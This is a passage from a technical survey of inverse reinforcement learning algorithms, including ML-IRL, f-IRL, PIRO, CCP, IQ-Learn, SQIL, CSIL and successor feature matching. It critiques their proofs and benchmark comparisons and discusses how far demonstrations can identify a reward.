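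The experiments don't test this algorithm directly. They use soft actor-critic with ten episodes per reward step, and reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The average scores over three runs were good, including 5,182 on a two-legged walker whose expert scored 5,344. These scores support the practical version of ML-IRL, but they provide little evidence about single temporal-difference steps or infinitely wide networks.

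### Matching states with f-IRL

f-IRL, a single-loop method from 2021, uses a reward on states alone and tries to match how often the expert visits each state. It can work with several measures of the difference between two distributions, known as f-divergences. Chen and colleagues give the gradient for the KL divergence. Up to a constant factor, and with the expert's and learner's state distributions written as $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\theta$, it is

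$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\theta) \;\propto\; -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left(\sum_t \frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)},\;\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right).$$

The first sum is large for runs through states that the expert visits more often than the learner does. The covariance shows which changes to $\theta$ would raise the total reward of those runs relative to others. A step that reduces the divergence changes $\theta$ in this way, so the learner then visits those states more often.

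The likelihood gradient for a state-only reward is also proportional to a covariance, but over individual states:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}_{s\sim\rho_\theta}\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)},\;\; \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s)\right).$$

It pairs each state's ratio with the reward gradient at the same state, while f-IRL pairs the totals for whole runs. Chen and colleagues claim that the two gradients always point in opposite directions, so that minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the likelihood. This is true if every run visits a single state, but not in general. In the route problem, the likelihood gradient is zero at $\theta = -1.06$, but the KL divergence between the state distributions is smallest at about $-1.01$. The proof wrongly replaces the average covariance within runs with the covariance over all states, ignoring differences between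 runs.

The two methods still share a solution whenever some reward in the family reproduces the expert's state distribution exactly. That reward makes every ratio 1, so both covariances are zero. The difference between the methods matters when no reward fits perfectly, as in the one-parameter route problem.

### PIRO and its surrogate objective

ML-IRL's theorem allows the likelihood to fall in some rounds, as long as the gradient becomes small on average. Chen and colleagues wanted a method whose updates never lower the likelihood. They based it on TRPO, which offers a similar guarantee for policies under a fixed reward. They call the theoretical method Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) and its practical version Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO).

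TRRO first solves the forward problem exactly for the current reward parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, which gives the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It then holds this policy fixed and considers the surrogate objective

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

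At $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the likelihood. Elsewhere it overestimates the likelihood, because it keeps the learner's behaviour fixed when the reward changes. In the route problem, moving $\theta$ from $-0.6$ to $-0.7$ raises the surrogate by 0.0222 but the likelihood by only 0.0195. In this problem the surrogate is linear in $\theta$, so maximising it without restriction would lower $\theta$ forever.

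TRRO therefore subtracts a penalty for changing the reward:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta\,\big[\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\,\varepsilon(\theta)\big], \qquad \varepsilon(\theta) = \max_{s,a}\,|r_\theta(s,a) - r_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(s,a)|.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the bracketed expression is never above the likelihood if rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and

$$C = \frac{2|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{(5-\gamma)|A|R + (2+\gamma-\gamma^2)|A|\log|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

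where $|A|$ is the number of actions. At $\theta_{\text{old}}$ the expression equals the likelihood, so a new $\theta$ that increases it must increase the likelihood as well.

### When the best guaranteed step is no step

With this value of $C$, however, no new reward can increase the expression. To see why, we can compare the surrogate's possible gain with the penalty. If the reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$ at any state-action pair, the expert's return changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and so does the old policy's. Since the entropy term doesn't depend on $\theta$,

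$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term of $C$ alone gives a penalty of $2|A|\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is at least $|A|/(1-\gamma)$ times this gain. With two or more actions, any change to the reward lowers the expression, so the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged. The guarantee that the likelihood never decreases then holds trivially, because the likelihood never changes.

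Chen and colleagues use the example of CartPole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. With $|A| = 2$, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, they calculate $C$ to be about 111,374. The surrogate can gain at most 20 per unit of $\varepsilon$, so the penalty is more than 5,000 times too large for any step to produce a net gain.

In a footnote, they acknowledge that the expression might have a local maximum at $\theta_{\text{old}}$. They call this a known limitation of such methods, say the search range would need to be wider, and leave the matter outside the paper's scope. But with the printed constants, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is a global maximum in every round, so a wider search would find nothing better.

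The underlying difficulty is that the penalty is proportional to the step, so it can outweigh the gain however small the step is. The surrogate's error grows only with the square of the step when steps are small, because the surrogate and the likelihood have the same gradient at $\theta_{\text{old}}$. In the route problem, halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the error from 0.0028 to 0.0007. A quadratic penalty would always leave room for some improvement.

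Zeng and colleagues' assumptions already imply such a guarantee. They show that the likelihood's gradient changes by at most $L_c$ per unit change in $\theta$. A standard result in optimisation then implies that an exact gradient step with $\alpha < 2/L_c$ increases the likelihood whenever the gradient isn't zero. In the route problem $L_c$ is $2/3$, so any step size below 3 raises the likelihood in every round. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that gradient updates cannot rigorously ensure improvement, at least for rewards that satisfy these assumptions. Both guarantees require an exact inner solve, so neither removes the bias of single-loop methods.

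### The relaxed algorithm

PIRO drops the theoretical constant and replaces it with an adjustable coefficient $c$. It also replaces the largest change in reward with

$$\bar\varepsilon(\theta) = \Big(\sum_{(s,a)} \big(r_\theta(s,a) - r_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the sum covers sampled state-action pairs from the expert and the learner. Each round has three steps:

1. Improve the policy with $k$ rounds of soft actor-critic, continuing from the previous policy.
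2. Take $n$ gradient steps on the surrogate minus $c\,\bar\varepsilon(\theta)$.
3. Adjust $c$. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is more than 1.5 times a target, multiply $c$ by 1.5. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is less than the target divided by 1.5, divide $c$ by 1.5.

The main experiments used a target of 0.5. On CartPole, the adaptive coefficient gave an average final score of 313.6, compared with 19.1 for the theoretical constant.

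The published settings for the main experiments list $k = 1$ and $n = 1$, so each round has only one reward step. That step starts at $\theta_{\text{old}}$, where the penalty is zero and has no well-defined gradient. If the software treats that gradient as zero, as is common, the penalty doesn't affect the step, and PIRO makes the same kind of update as ML-IRL. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the target or the two factors of 1.5 within a moderate range made little difference to the scores, which is consistent with the penalty having no effect.

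### PIRO's results and its baselines

Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with twelve other methods on nine simulated tasks, averaging five runs. Each task had one expert trajectory, except pen manipulation with a robotic hand, which had ten.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
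| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Pen manipulation | 1,063 | −9 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO had the highest score on every task except the hopper, where GAIL and IQ-Learn did better. (IQ-Learn learns action-values directly, an approach the next section covers.) On pen manipulation, PIRO reached about a quarter of the expert's score, although the next best method, behavioural cloning, scored only 44.

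Some of the baselines did far worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in other papers. Chen and colleagues say they used the same demonstrations for the walking robots as the f-IRL and ML-IRL papers. The table compares their baseline scores with the scores from Zeng and colleagues' own runs of f-IRL, and with the scores from the original IQ-Learn paper that both Zeng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues quote.

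| Task | f-IRL, PIRO paper | f-IRL, ML-IRL paper | IQ-Learn, PIRO paper | IQ-Learn, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 362 | 3,075 | 3,425 | 3,546 |
| Walker | 244 | 4,464 | 3,023 | 5,134 |
| Ant | 980 | 4,572 | 3,590 | 4,363 |
| Humanoid | 470 | 5,244 | 1,848 | 5,227 |

The low IQ-Learn scores are less surprising, because neither Zeng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues could always reproduce the original results. But f-IRL's scores are between about a fifth and an eighteenth of its earlier scores. Chen and colleagues standardised the batch sizes and the amount of training but kept the other settings from the original papers, which may have disadvantaged some methods. PIRO's large lead over f-IRL is therefore weak evidence that PIRO is the better algorithm.

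The comparison with ML-IRL is more informative. On the hopper, walker, ant and humanoid, ML-IRL scored higher in the PIRO paper than in the original ML-IRL paper, so it doesn't seem to have been a weak baseline there. PIRO still beat it by 849 points on the walker and 382 on the humanoid, but by only 46 on the hopper. The PIRO paper's table of scores doesn't show how much they varied between runs. PIRO's reward network also had 128 units per layer, compared with 64 in the original ML-IRL experiments.

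The difference is clearest in the mazes, with 25.7 against 4.2 in the small one. If the two algorithms made the same kind of reward update, this difference would have to come from the network, the policy training or other settings. Running PIRO with $c$ set to zero and everything else unchanged would show how much the penalty contributes.

Chen and colleagues also applied PIRO to twenty annotated 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo. The algorithm had to predict which of 25 actions an animal would take, including moves between zones of the enclosure. PIRO matched the frequencies of movement between zones more closely than the other methods. Nobody knows a meerkat's true reward, so this test measures how well PIRO imitates the animals, but not whether the reward it learned is correct.

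## Methods that avoid repeated forward solving

Single-loop methods divide the forward problem into small steps, but they still have to keep a policy up to date with a changing reward. Other methods avoid this. Some evaluate each action by assuming the expert's recorded behaviour will follow it, so they don't need to plan. Others search over action-values instead of rewards, because a soft-optimal policy can be computed directly from its action-values.

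### Values from the expert's own choices

In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed a cheaper alternative to Rust's nested estimator. It relies on conditional choice probabilities (CCPs), the economists' term for the probability of each action in a given state. The CCP method first estimates the expert's policy $\hat\pi_E$ from how often the expert takes each action in each state. It then uses this policy to value the future:

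$$\hat Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_b \hat\pi_E(b|s')\big[\hat Q_\theta(s',b) - \log\hat\pi_E(b|s')\big].$$

The policy on the right doesn't depend on $\theta$, so for a linear reward the solution is

$$\hat Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\mu_E(s,a) + h_E(s,a).$$

Here $\mu_E(s,a)$ holds the expected feature totals from taking action $a$ and then acting like the expert, and $h_E(s,a)$ is the expected entropy of the expert's later choices. The algorithm computes both once, then assumes the learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp\hat Q_\theta$, so fitting $\theta$ is an ordinary logistic regression.

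In the route problem, the expert took "cut" on two of its nine visits to R, so the CCP value of R is $0.222\,\theta + 0.530$, whereas the exact soft value is $\log(1+e^\theta)$. At $\theta=-1.06$ these are 0.294 and 0.298, and the CCP estimate of $\theta$ agrees with the full loop's to two decimal places. The CCP value at R is lower than the exact value by the KL divergence between the expert's estimated policy and the soft-optimal one, which is very small when the two policies are similar.

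The estimate can be poor with less data. If there are only three demonstrations, one on the two-cell route and two on the grass-free route, the estimated policy never takes "cut". The CCP method therefore gives R a value of zero, which leaves out the benefit of having a choice there. It finds $\theta\approx-0.64$, while the full loop finds $-0.52$.

Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL, 2002) corrects this by repeating the procedure. After fitting $\theta$, it replaces $\hat\pi_E$ with the learner's new policy, recomputes the values and fits $\theta$ again. In the three-trip example, the second round gives about $-0.52$. NPL converges to the solution of Rust's method if the first policy estimate is close enough to the soft-optimal policy.

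Sharma, Kitani and Groeger brought the CCP method into machine learning in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017). Sanghvi and colleagues later compared CCP and NPL with maximum causal entropy IRL, a fully nested method. The table shows average training times in seconds.

| Task | Maximum causal entropy | NPL | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
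| Objectworld, 16 by 16 | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Objectworld, 32 by 32 | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld, 64 by 64 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

(All three objectworlds had four colours.) On the largest grid, CCP was about 100 times as fast as maximum causal entropy IRL.

The effect on accuracy depended on the features. In a grid with only three features (path, obstacle and goal), maximum causal entropy IRL did well with few demonstrations, while CCP and NPL did poorly. A few demonstrations are enough to show that the expert avoids obstacles in general, but CCP and NPL also need data on what the expert does in particular states. The gap closed with more demonstrations. In the mountain-car task, where every state had its own feature, all three methods were inaccurate with few demonstrations and became about equally good at around 400. On objectworld, with neural rewards, they performed similarly whether data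 was scarce or plentiful.

The faster methods therefore make most sense when demonstrations are plentiful, or when the features are too specific for a few demonstrations to help any method. The versions in this comparison also need a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. They store how often the expert's policy reaches each state from every starting state and action, which takes 300 million numbers for 10,000 states and three actions.

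### Classification and vanishing gradients

Structured classification IRL (SCIRL), which Klein and colleagues introduced in 2012, also uses the expert's behaviour to predict what follows each action, but treats the expert as strictly optimal. It drops the entropy term, gives each action the score $\theta^\top\mu_E(s,a)$, and trains a classifier to give the expert's recorded action the highest score in each state. If the classifier succeeds in every state, no single change of action would improve the expert's policy, so the expert is optimal for the reward defined by $\theta$.

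In the route problem, any negative $\theta$ classifies 16 of the expert's 19 recorded choices correctly. The size of $\theta$ depends on the margin the classifier requires, as in maximum margin planning. SCIRL never solves a forward problem, but it needs information about what would follow the actions the expert didn't take. The demonstrations alone may not provide this, so the algorithm may need the dynamics or extra data. Sanghvi and colleagues point out that it is also limited to linear rewards.

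Pirotta and Restelli's 2016 method uses a weaker test of optimality. It fits a policy $\pi_w$ to the demonstrations, then looks for a reward under which small changes to the policy parameters $w$ would not improve the return. For a linear reward, this condition is

$$\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[G] = \sum_i \theta_i\,\nabla_w\,\mu_i(\pi_w) = 0.$$

The algorithm can estimate each feature's gradient from the demonstrations, so choosing $\theta$ requires no further policy training. It must also fix the magnitude of $\theta$, because a reward of zero always satisfies the condition.

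Suppose a robot mixes the grass-free route, which takes three minutes, with the two-cell route, which takes one. Each trip shifted to the two-cell route adds two grass cells and saves two minutes, so the gradient is zero if a grass cell and a minute have the same reward. Weighting them equally is sensible, but the gradient is zero whether the robot dislikes both or enjoys both. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, note that the zero-gradient condition leaves IRL ambiguous. Checking that the policy is at a maximum requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a policy with many parameters.

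### From rewards to action-values

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the inner solve by searching over action-values. The starting point is the soft Bellman equation, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a).$$

Any function $Q$ defines a reward in this way, and the policy $\exp(Q-V)$ is soft-optimal for that reward by construction. There is therefore no forward problem left to solve. Substituting $r_Q$ into the likelihood objective from the section on noisily optimal learners gives

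$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The two-level problem over a reward and its best policy is now a single maximisation over $Q$. The objective is concave in $Q$ because $V$ is convex in $Q$ and appears only with a minus sign. This concavity is lost when a neural network represents $Q$, as it is when one represents the reward.

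However, if $Q$ can be any function, this objective is equivalent to behavioural cloning. The value terms from successive steps cancel, leaving the log-probability of the expert's actions under $\exp(Q-V)$. Every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so planning adds information only if the reward is restricted.

IQ-Learn therefore subtracts a penalty on the reward. The version in its main experiments uses

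$$\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)^2\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty. Keeping $r_Q$ small forces the value of an action to be close to the discounted value of the states it leads to, which is how the dynamics affect the learned policy. As in the game behind GAIL, the penalty determines the measure of mismatch. This one gives the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two occupancy measures. The simple argument for concavity then holds only while rewards stay below $2\alpha$, because beyond that point a higher reward lowers the objective.

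With a small set of actions, the algorithm only has to take gradient steps on $Q$. With continuous actions, it cannot compute the sum in $V$ exactly, so it also trains a policy network with soft actor-critic. This brings back some alternation between two networks, but the policy has a known target, $\exp(Q-V)$. Garg and colleagues report that implementing the algorithm takes fewer than 15 lines of code on top of standard soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic.

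With one demonstration on the simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert. GAIL and two related methods scored less than 650. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn reached the expert's level on the Atari game Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to IQ-Learn. In the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, it scored 3,826 on the half-cheetah, where the expert scored 12,266 and ML-IRL 11,873. In the small ant maze, IQ-Learn scored 3.9. ML-IRL, which learns an explicit reward, scored only 4.2 there, so IQ-Learn's implicit reward alone doesn't explain its poor result.

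### Constant rewards and rewards from a clone

Soft Q imitation learning (*SQIL*; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses fixed rewards instead of learning them. It assigns a reward of 1 to every transition in the demonstrations and 0 to every transition the learner collects, then runs soft Q-learning on both sets.

The loss shows how this relates to IQ-Learn. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error in the soft Bellman equation, which for SQIL is

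$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[(r_Q-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\big[r_Q^2\big].$$

Expanding the first square gives one term that raises the expert's average implied reward and another that penalises the square of the implied reward. Both terms also appear in IQ-Learn, but SQIL's loss has no separate term for the value of the starting state. SQIL's reward labels also become contradictory as the learner improves, because the same action in the same state earns 1 in the demonstrations and 0 in the learner's own experience. This may help explain the performance collapses mentioned in the section on games.

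In its original tests, SQIL outperformed behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL on image-based and simpler tasks. Garg and colleagues found that SQIL wasn't competitive on the simulated robots when given a single demonstration. On the Atari games, IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as SQIL, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

Coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL) gets its reward from a behavioural clone. Watson and colleagues fit a policy $\hat\pi$ to the demonstrations and define

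$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\log\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)},$$

where $p$ is a uniform policy and $\alpha$ is a temperature. Apart from the temperature and the comparison with $p$, this is the reward $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ from the section on how the reward is written. If the clone is soft-optimal for the expert's true reward, the soft Bellman equation shows that $\tilde r$ differs from that reward only by potential shaping. In the route problem with $\alpha=1$, the expert's choices give "short" a reward of $-1.61$ at A and "long" a reward of $+0.59$.

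The clone is already soft-optimal for $\tilde r$ at temperature $\alpha$, so CSIL continues training it with reinforcement learning at a lower temperature. This can improve on cloning if the clone acts at random in unfamiliar states. In that case, every action in an unfamiliar state has zero reward, while the expert's usual actions in familiar states have positive rewards, so training favours actions that lead back to familiar states. Ordinary neural networks don't reliably become random outside their training data, so Watson and colleagues designed a network that approximately does. They found that correcting the reward during training can also help.

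They tested this on a small gridworld with a forbidden state. They trained the agents without wind, then ran the policies with wind that added random disturbances. The expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044 and GAIL 0.043, while behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn each scored 0.002. This test measures how robust the policies are, since none of the agents used its reward to plan again for the windy grid.

On tasks with a simulated robotic hand, CSIL matched or outperformed behavioural cloning, while methods based on a game between reward and policy did poorly. Starting IQ-Learn from a clone helped only briefly, because IQ-Learn's randomly initialised reward soon made the policy lose the behaviour it had copied. CSIL's reward agrees with the clone from the start, but is less useful when the clone is poor. When the learner had only recorded data and a few demonstrations, none of the methods, including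 CSIL, solved the simulated walking tasks. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts CSIL to fine-tune large robot policies.

### Matching successor features

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, dispense with a learned reward in a different way. Successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted feature totals after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Their average over the policy's first actions is the feature expectation $\mu(\pi)$. The method, SFM, trains a network to predict the successor features of the current policy and computes the direction

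$$w = \mu_E - \mu(\pi).$$

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm uses a similar direction as its reward parameters, then solves the forward problem for them. SFM takes only a small policy step that increases $w^\top\psi^\pi(s,a)$. Since $w$ is itself the gap in feature expectations, this is a gradient step that reduces half the squared distance between the two agents:

$$-\nabla_\pi\,\tfrac12\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|^2 = \big(\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\big)^\top\nabla_\pi\,\mu(\pi).$$

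SFM is therefore a single reinforcement learning run with a changing target, and has no separate reward network. In the route problem, a learner that picks the three routes equally often has $w=0.4-1=-0.6$, so the next step reduces how much grass it crosses. When the averages match, $w$ is zero, so there is no reward left to use elsewhere.

If the features depend only on states, SFM doesn't need the expert's actions, so it could learn from video or motion capture. CSIL and the standard form of IQ-Learn do need them. Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and features learned during training. Its average normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors', and it clearly outperformed IQ-Learn. With a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, SFM did almost as well, while the adversarial baselines did considerably worse.

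SFM worked best overall with features trained to predict the next state. Random features did well on four-legged robots but not on the other tasks. The learner still has to explore, so SFM doesn't remove the difficulty that Swamy and colleagues identified in the standard loop.

### Explicit or implicit rewards

Researchers disagree about whether an implicit reward, such as the one IQ-Learn derives from $Q$, can replace an explicit one. Swamy and colleagues object that $Q$, unlike a reward, has to describe the environment's dynamics, because it includes what happens after an action. A method that learns $Q$ therefore uses data and computation to learn the dynamics, then has to remove them to extract the reward. Fitting a separate model to the extracted reward can add further errors.

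IQ-Learn's formula for extracting a reward shows why this matters. It assigns each transition the reward

$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

Suppose that trying a gate has no reward of its own. If the gate is open, the robot crosses no grass afterwards, and if it is shut, the robot has to cross four cells of grass with a reward of $-1$ each. The gate is open half the time, so with no discounting, trying it has an action-value of $-2$. The formula then gives a reward of $-2$ when the gate is open and $+2$ when it is shut, which average to the true reward of zero.

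Now suppose the gate is open 90% of the time. Trying it should be worth $-0.4$. But the average extracted reward is now $-1.6$, and adding the expected later reward of $-0.4$ gives $-2$ again. The same thing happens in general. If the robot plans with this reward under any new dynamics $P'$, each action's value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P'}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')+\gamma V(s')\big] = Q(s,a).$$

As long as the same states and actions are available, the robot gets back its old policy. Averaging the reward over the original dynamics first would avoid this problem, but that requires a model of those dynamics or a second round of fitting. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and can't simply be transferred. They suggest training an explicit reward model from the finished $Q$, which is the extra step that Swamy and colleagues criticise.

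Pooling data across environments is awkward for the same reason. Ziebart and colleagues could fit one set of reward weights to taxi trips with thousands of destinations because the weights described roads and turns. The action-value of a turn depends on where the driver is going, so a single $Q$ would need the destination as an input, as well as information about the dynamics if those also differed. Swamy and colleagues argue that it isn't clear whether methods based on $Q$ would give consistent rewards in such cases, but they didn't test IQ-Learn.

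The argument for implicit rewards is that they take less computation and are simpler to train. IQ-Learn has no separate reward network, and Garg and colleagues found that the default settings of standard algorithms mostly worked, apart from the entropy weight. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an iteration of IQ-Learn took 7 to 57 seconds, compared with 93 to 166 for ML-IRL and 96 to 178 for PIRO, which both learn explicit rewards. But f-IRL also learns an explicit reward and took 16 to 85 seconds, while GAIL took 3 to 14. The form of the reward therefore can't account for the whole difference, and time per iteration doesn't show how long a method needs to reach a good policy.

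The evidence on transfer is also incomplete. On the simulated hopper, IQ-Learn's rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but this was in the environment where it had learned them. Chen and colleagues added wind to a simulated lunar lander and trained a new policy on PIRO's reward, and the lander usually landed successfully. They didn't repeat this with IQ-Learn's reward, so the test supports PIRO but doesn't show that an implicit reward would have failed. Transfer matters little to someone who only needs a policy for the original environment, and their choice depends mainly on how reliably each method trains.

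## What the recovered reward does and does not establish

People use IRL results to support three claims: that the learner behaves like the expert, that the reward predicts what the expert would do in other environments, and that the reward is what the expert values. Someone who wants a robot to copy a skill in one environment needs only the first claim, while a biologist who uses IRL to study an animal's goals needs the third.

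A closed gap supports only the first claim. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for a soft-optimal learner and unlimited data, a reward's min-max loss exceeds the lowest loss in the family by the entropy weight times the corresponding excess in KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. Both sets of trajectories come from the same environment and starting states, so two rewards that produce the same behaviour there have the same loss, however differently they would rank behaviour elsewhere.

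### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of such rewards. Choose any function of the state, $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each transition from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the additions cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

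The first term vanishes if the potential is zero where runs end, or if the run goes on forever with discounting. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Potential shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, whatever the dynamics. Slides from Brown University give the intuition for the undiscounted case that shaping must add no net reward for going round in a circle. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a different policy optimal.

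In the route problem, let the potential be $\Phi(R) = c$ at R and zero elsewhere. The robot then earns $c$ for entering R and loses $c$ for leaving it by either path. With $\theta = -1.06$, the soft value of R falls from 0.298 to $0.298 - c$, but the robot now earns $c$ for choosing "long", so that action's value is still 0.298. Every route total and every probability stays the same for any $c$.

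Now suppose trips can also end at R. Under the original reward, a soft-optimal robot at R stops 43% of the time, because neither stopping nor walking around carries a penalty. Under the altered reward with $c = 3$, it stops 94% of the time, because stopping lets it keep the bonus for entering R and avoid the penalty for leaving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) excludes this case by requiring the potential to be zero at terminal states. But if an algorithm learned the reward before trips could end at R, that requirement did not apply to R.

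Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what a soft-optimal policy leaves open when the reward depends on the state and action. For any function $v(s)$ and temperature $\beta$, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi_E(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes the expert's policy soft-optimal, with $v$ as its soft value, and no other reward does so with that $v$. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 100 are the values of $v$. Even a perfect record of the expert's policy says nothing about them. (Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward that merely restates the policy.)

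A reward on whole transitions, $r(s,a,s')$, is more ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues show that the soft-optimal policy then also stays the same under any change that preserves the average reward of each state-action pair. For example, the gate rewards extracted from $Q$ in the previous section were $-2$ and $+2$, but any $x$ and $-x$ would have fitted the same behaviour. Once the gate was open 90% of the time, those rewards would be wrong by $0.8x$ on average. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, one can choose any average rewards for the state-action pairs and find a reward that produces them and still fits the expert perfectly.

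Demonstrations also can't determine the size of the reward unless the temperature is known. A reward of $-2.12$ per grass cell with a temperature of 2 gives a route with $n$ grass cells a weight of $e^{-2.12n/2} = e^{-1.06n}$, the same as a reward of $-1.06$ with a temperature of 1. Cao and colleagues treat the temperature as known, so their results don't settle this. The difference is harmless if the robot plans with the learned reward alone, but it matters once someone adds another penalty in its own units. If the grass-free route takes longer and the extra time carries a penalty of 1.5, a strictly optimal robot crosses one grass cell at $-1.06$ but avoids it at $-2.12$.

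A strictly optimal expert reveals even less, since any reward with the same best actions explains the behaviour equally well. Any of these rewards is enough for planning in the original environment, because they all lead to the same actions. The ambiguity becomes a problem only when the reward's user needs something that the data don't determine.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the way an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. Observing behaviour under the same reward but with different dynamics or a different discount factor can separate the two.

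In the route problem, suppose a second expert has the same reward but discounts by 0.5 per step. Under the altered reward, this expert counts the full bonus for entering R but only half the charge for leaving one step later. The log-odds of "long" over "short" would therefore rise by $0.5c$. If the second expert's choices show no such rise, $c$ must be zero.

The general theorem shows that two soft-optimal experts who share a reward determine it up to an added constant, provided their situations are "value-distinguishing". This means that no change in the two experts' values, other than adding a constant to one of them, could leave both policies unchanged. The route problem doesn't quite meet this condition. A bonus for every action at A wouldn't change either expert's policy, because every trip starts there and never returns.

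Even when the condition holds, the two situations need to be clearly different. An error of 0.1 in the estimated log-odds becomes an error of 0.2 in $c$ with a discount factor of 0.5, and an error of 10 with a discount factor of 0.99. The experts must also have the same reward, which is hard to know when they are two different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this work. For strictly optimal experts, Cao and colleagues cite results by Amin and co-authors showing that a researcher who can choose suitable environments can recover a reward on states up to scale and a constant.

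A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. As the deadline approaches, the future matters less to the expert, much as if the expert were discounting it heavily. Kim and colleagues proved a result of this kind for deterministic dynamics in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. The reward must not change over time, the researcher must know the reward for the final state, and the agent's possible action sequences must produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits. A task of $d+1$ steps is long enough if the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, and every other state is at most $d$ moves away.

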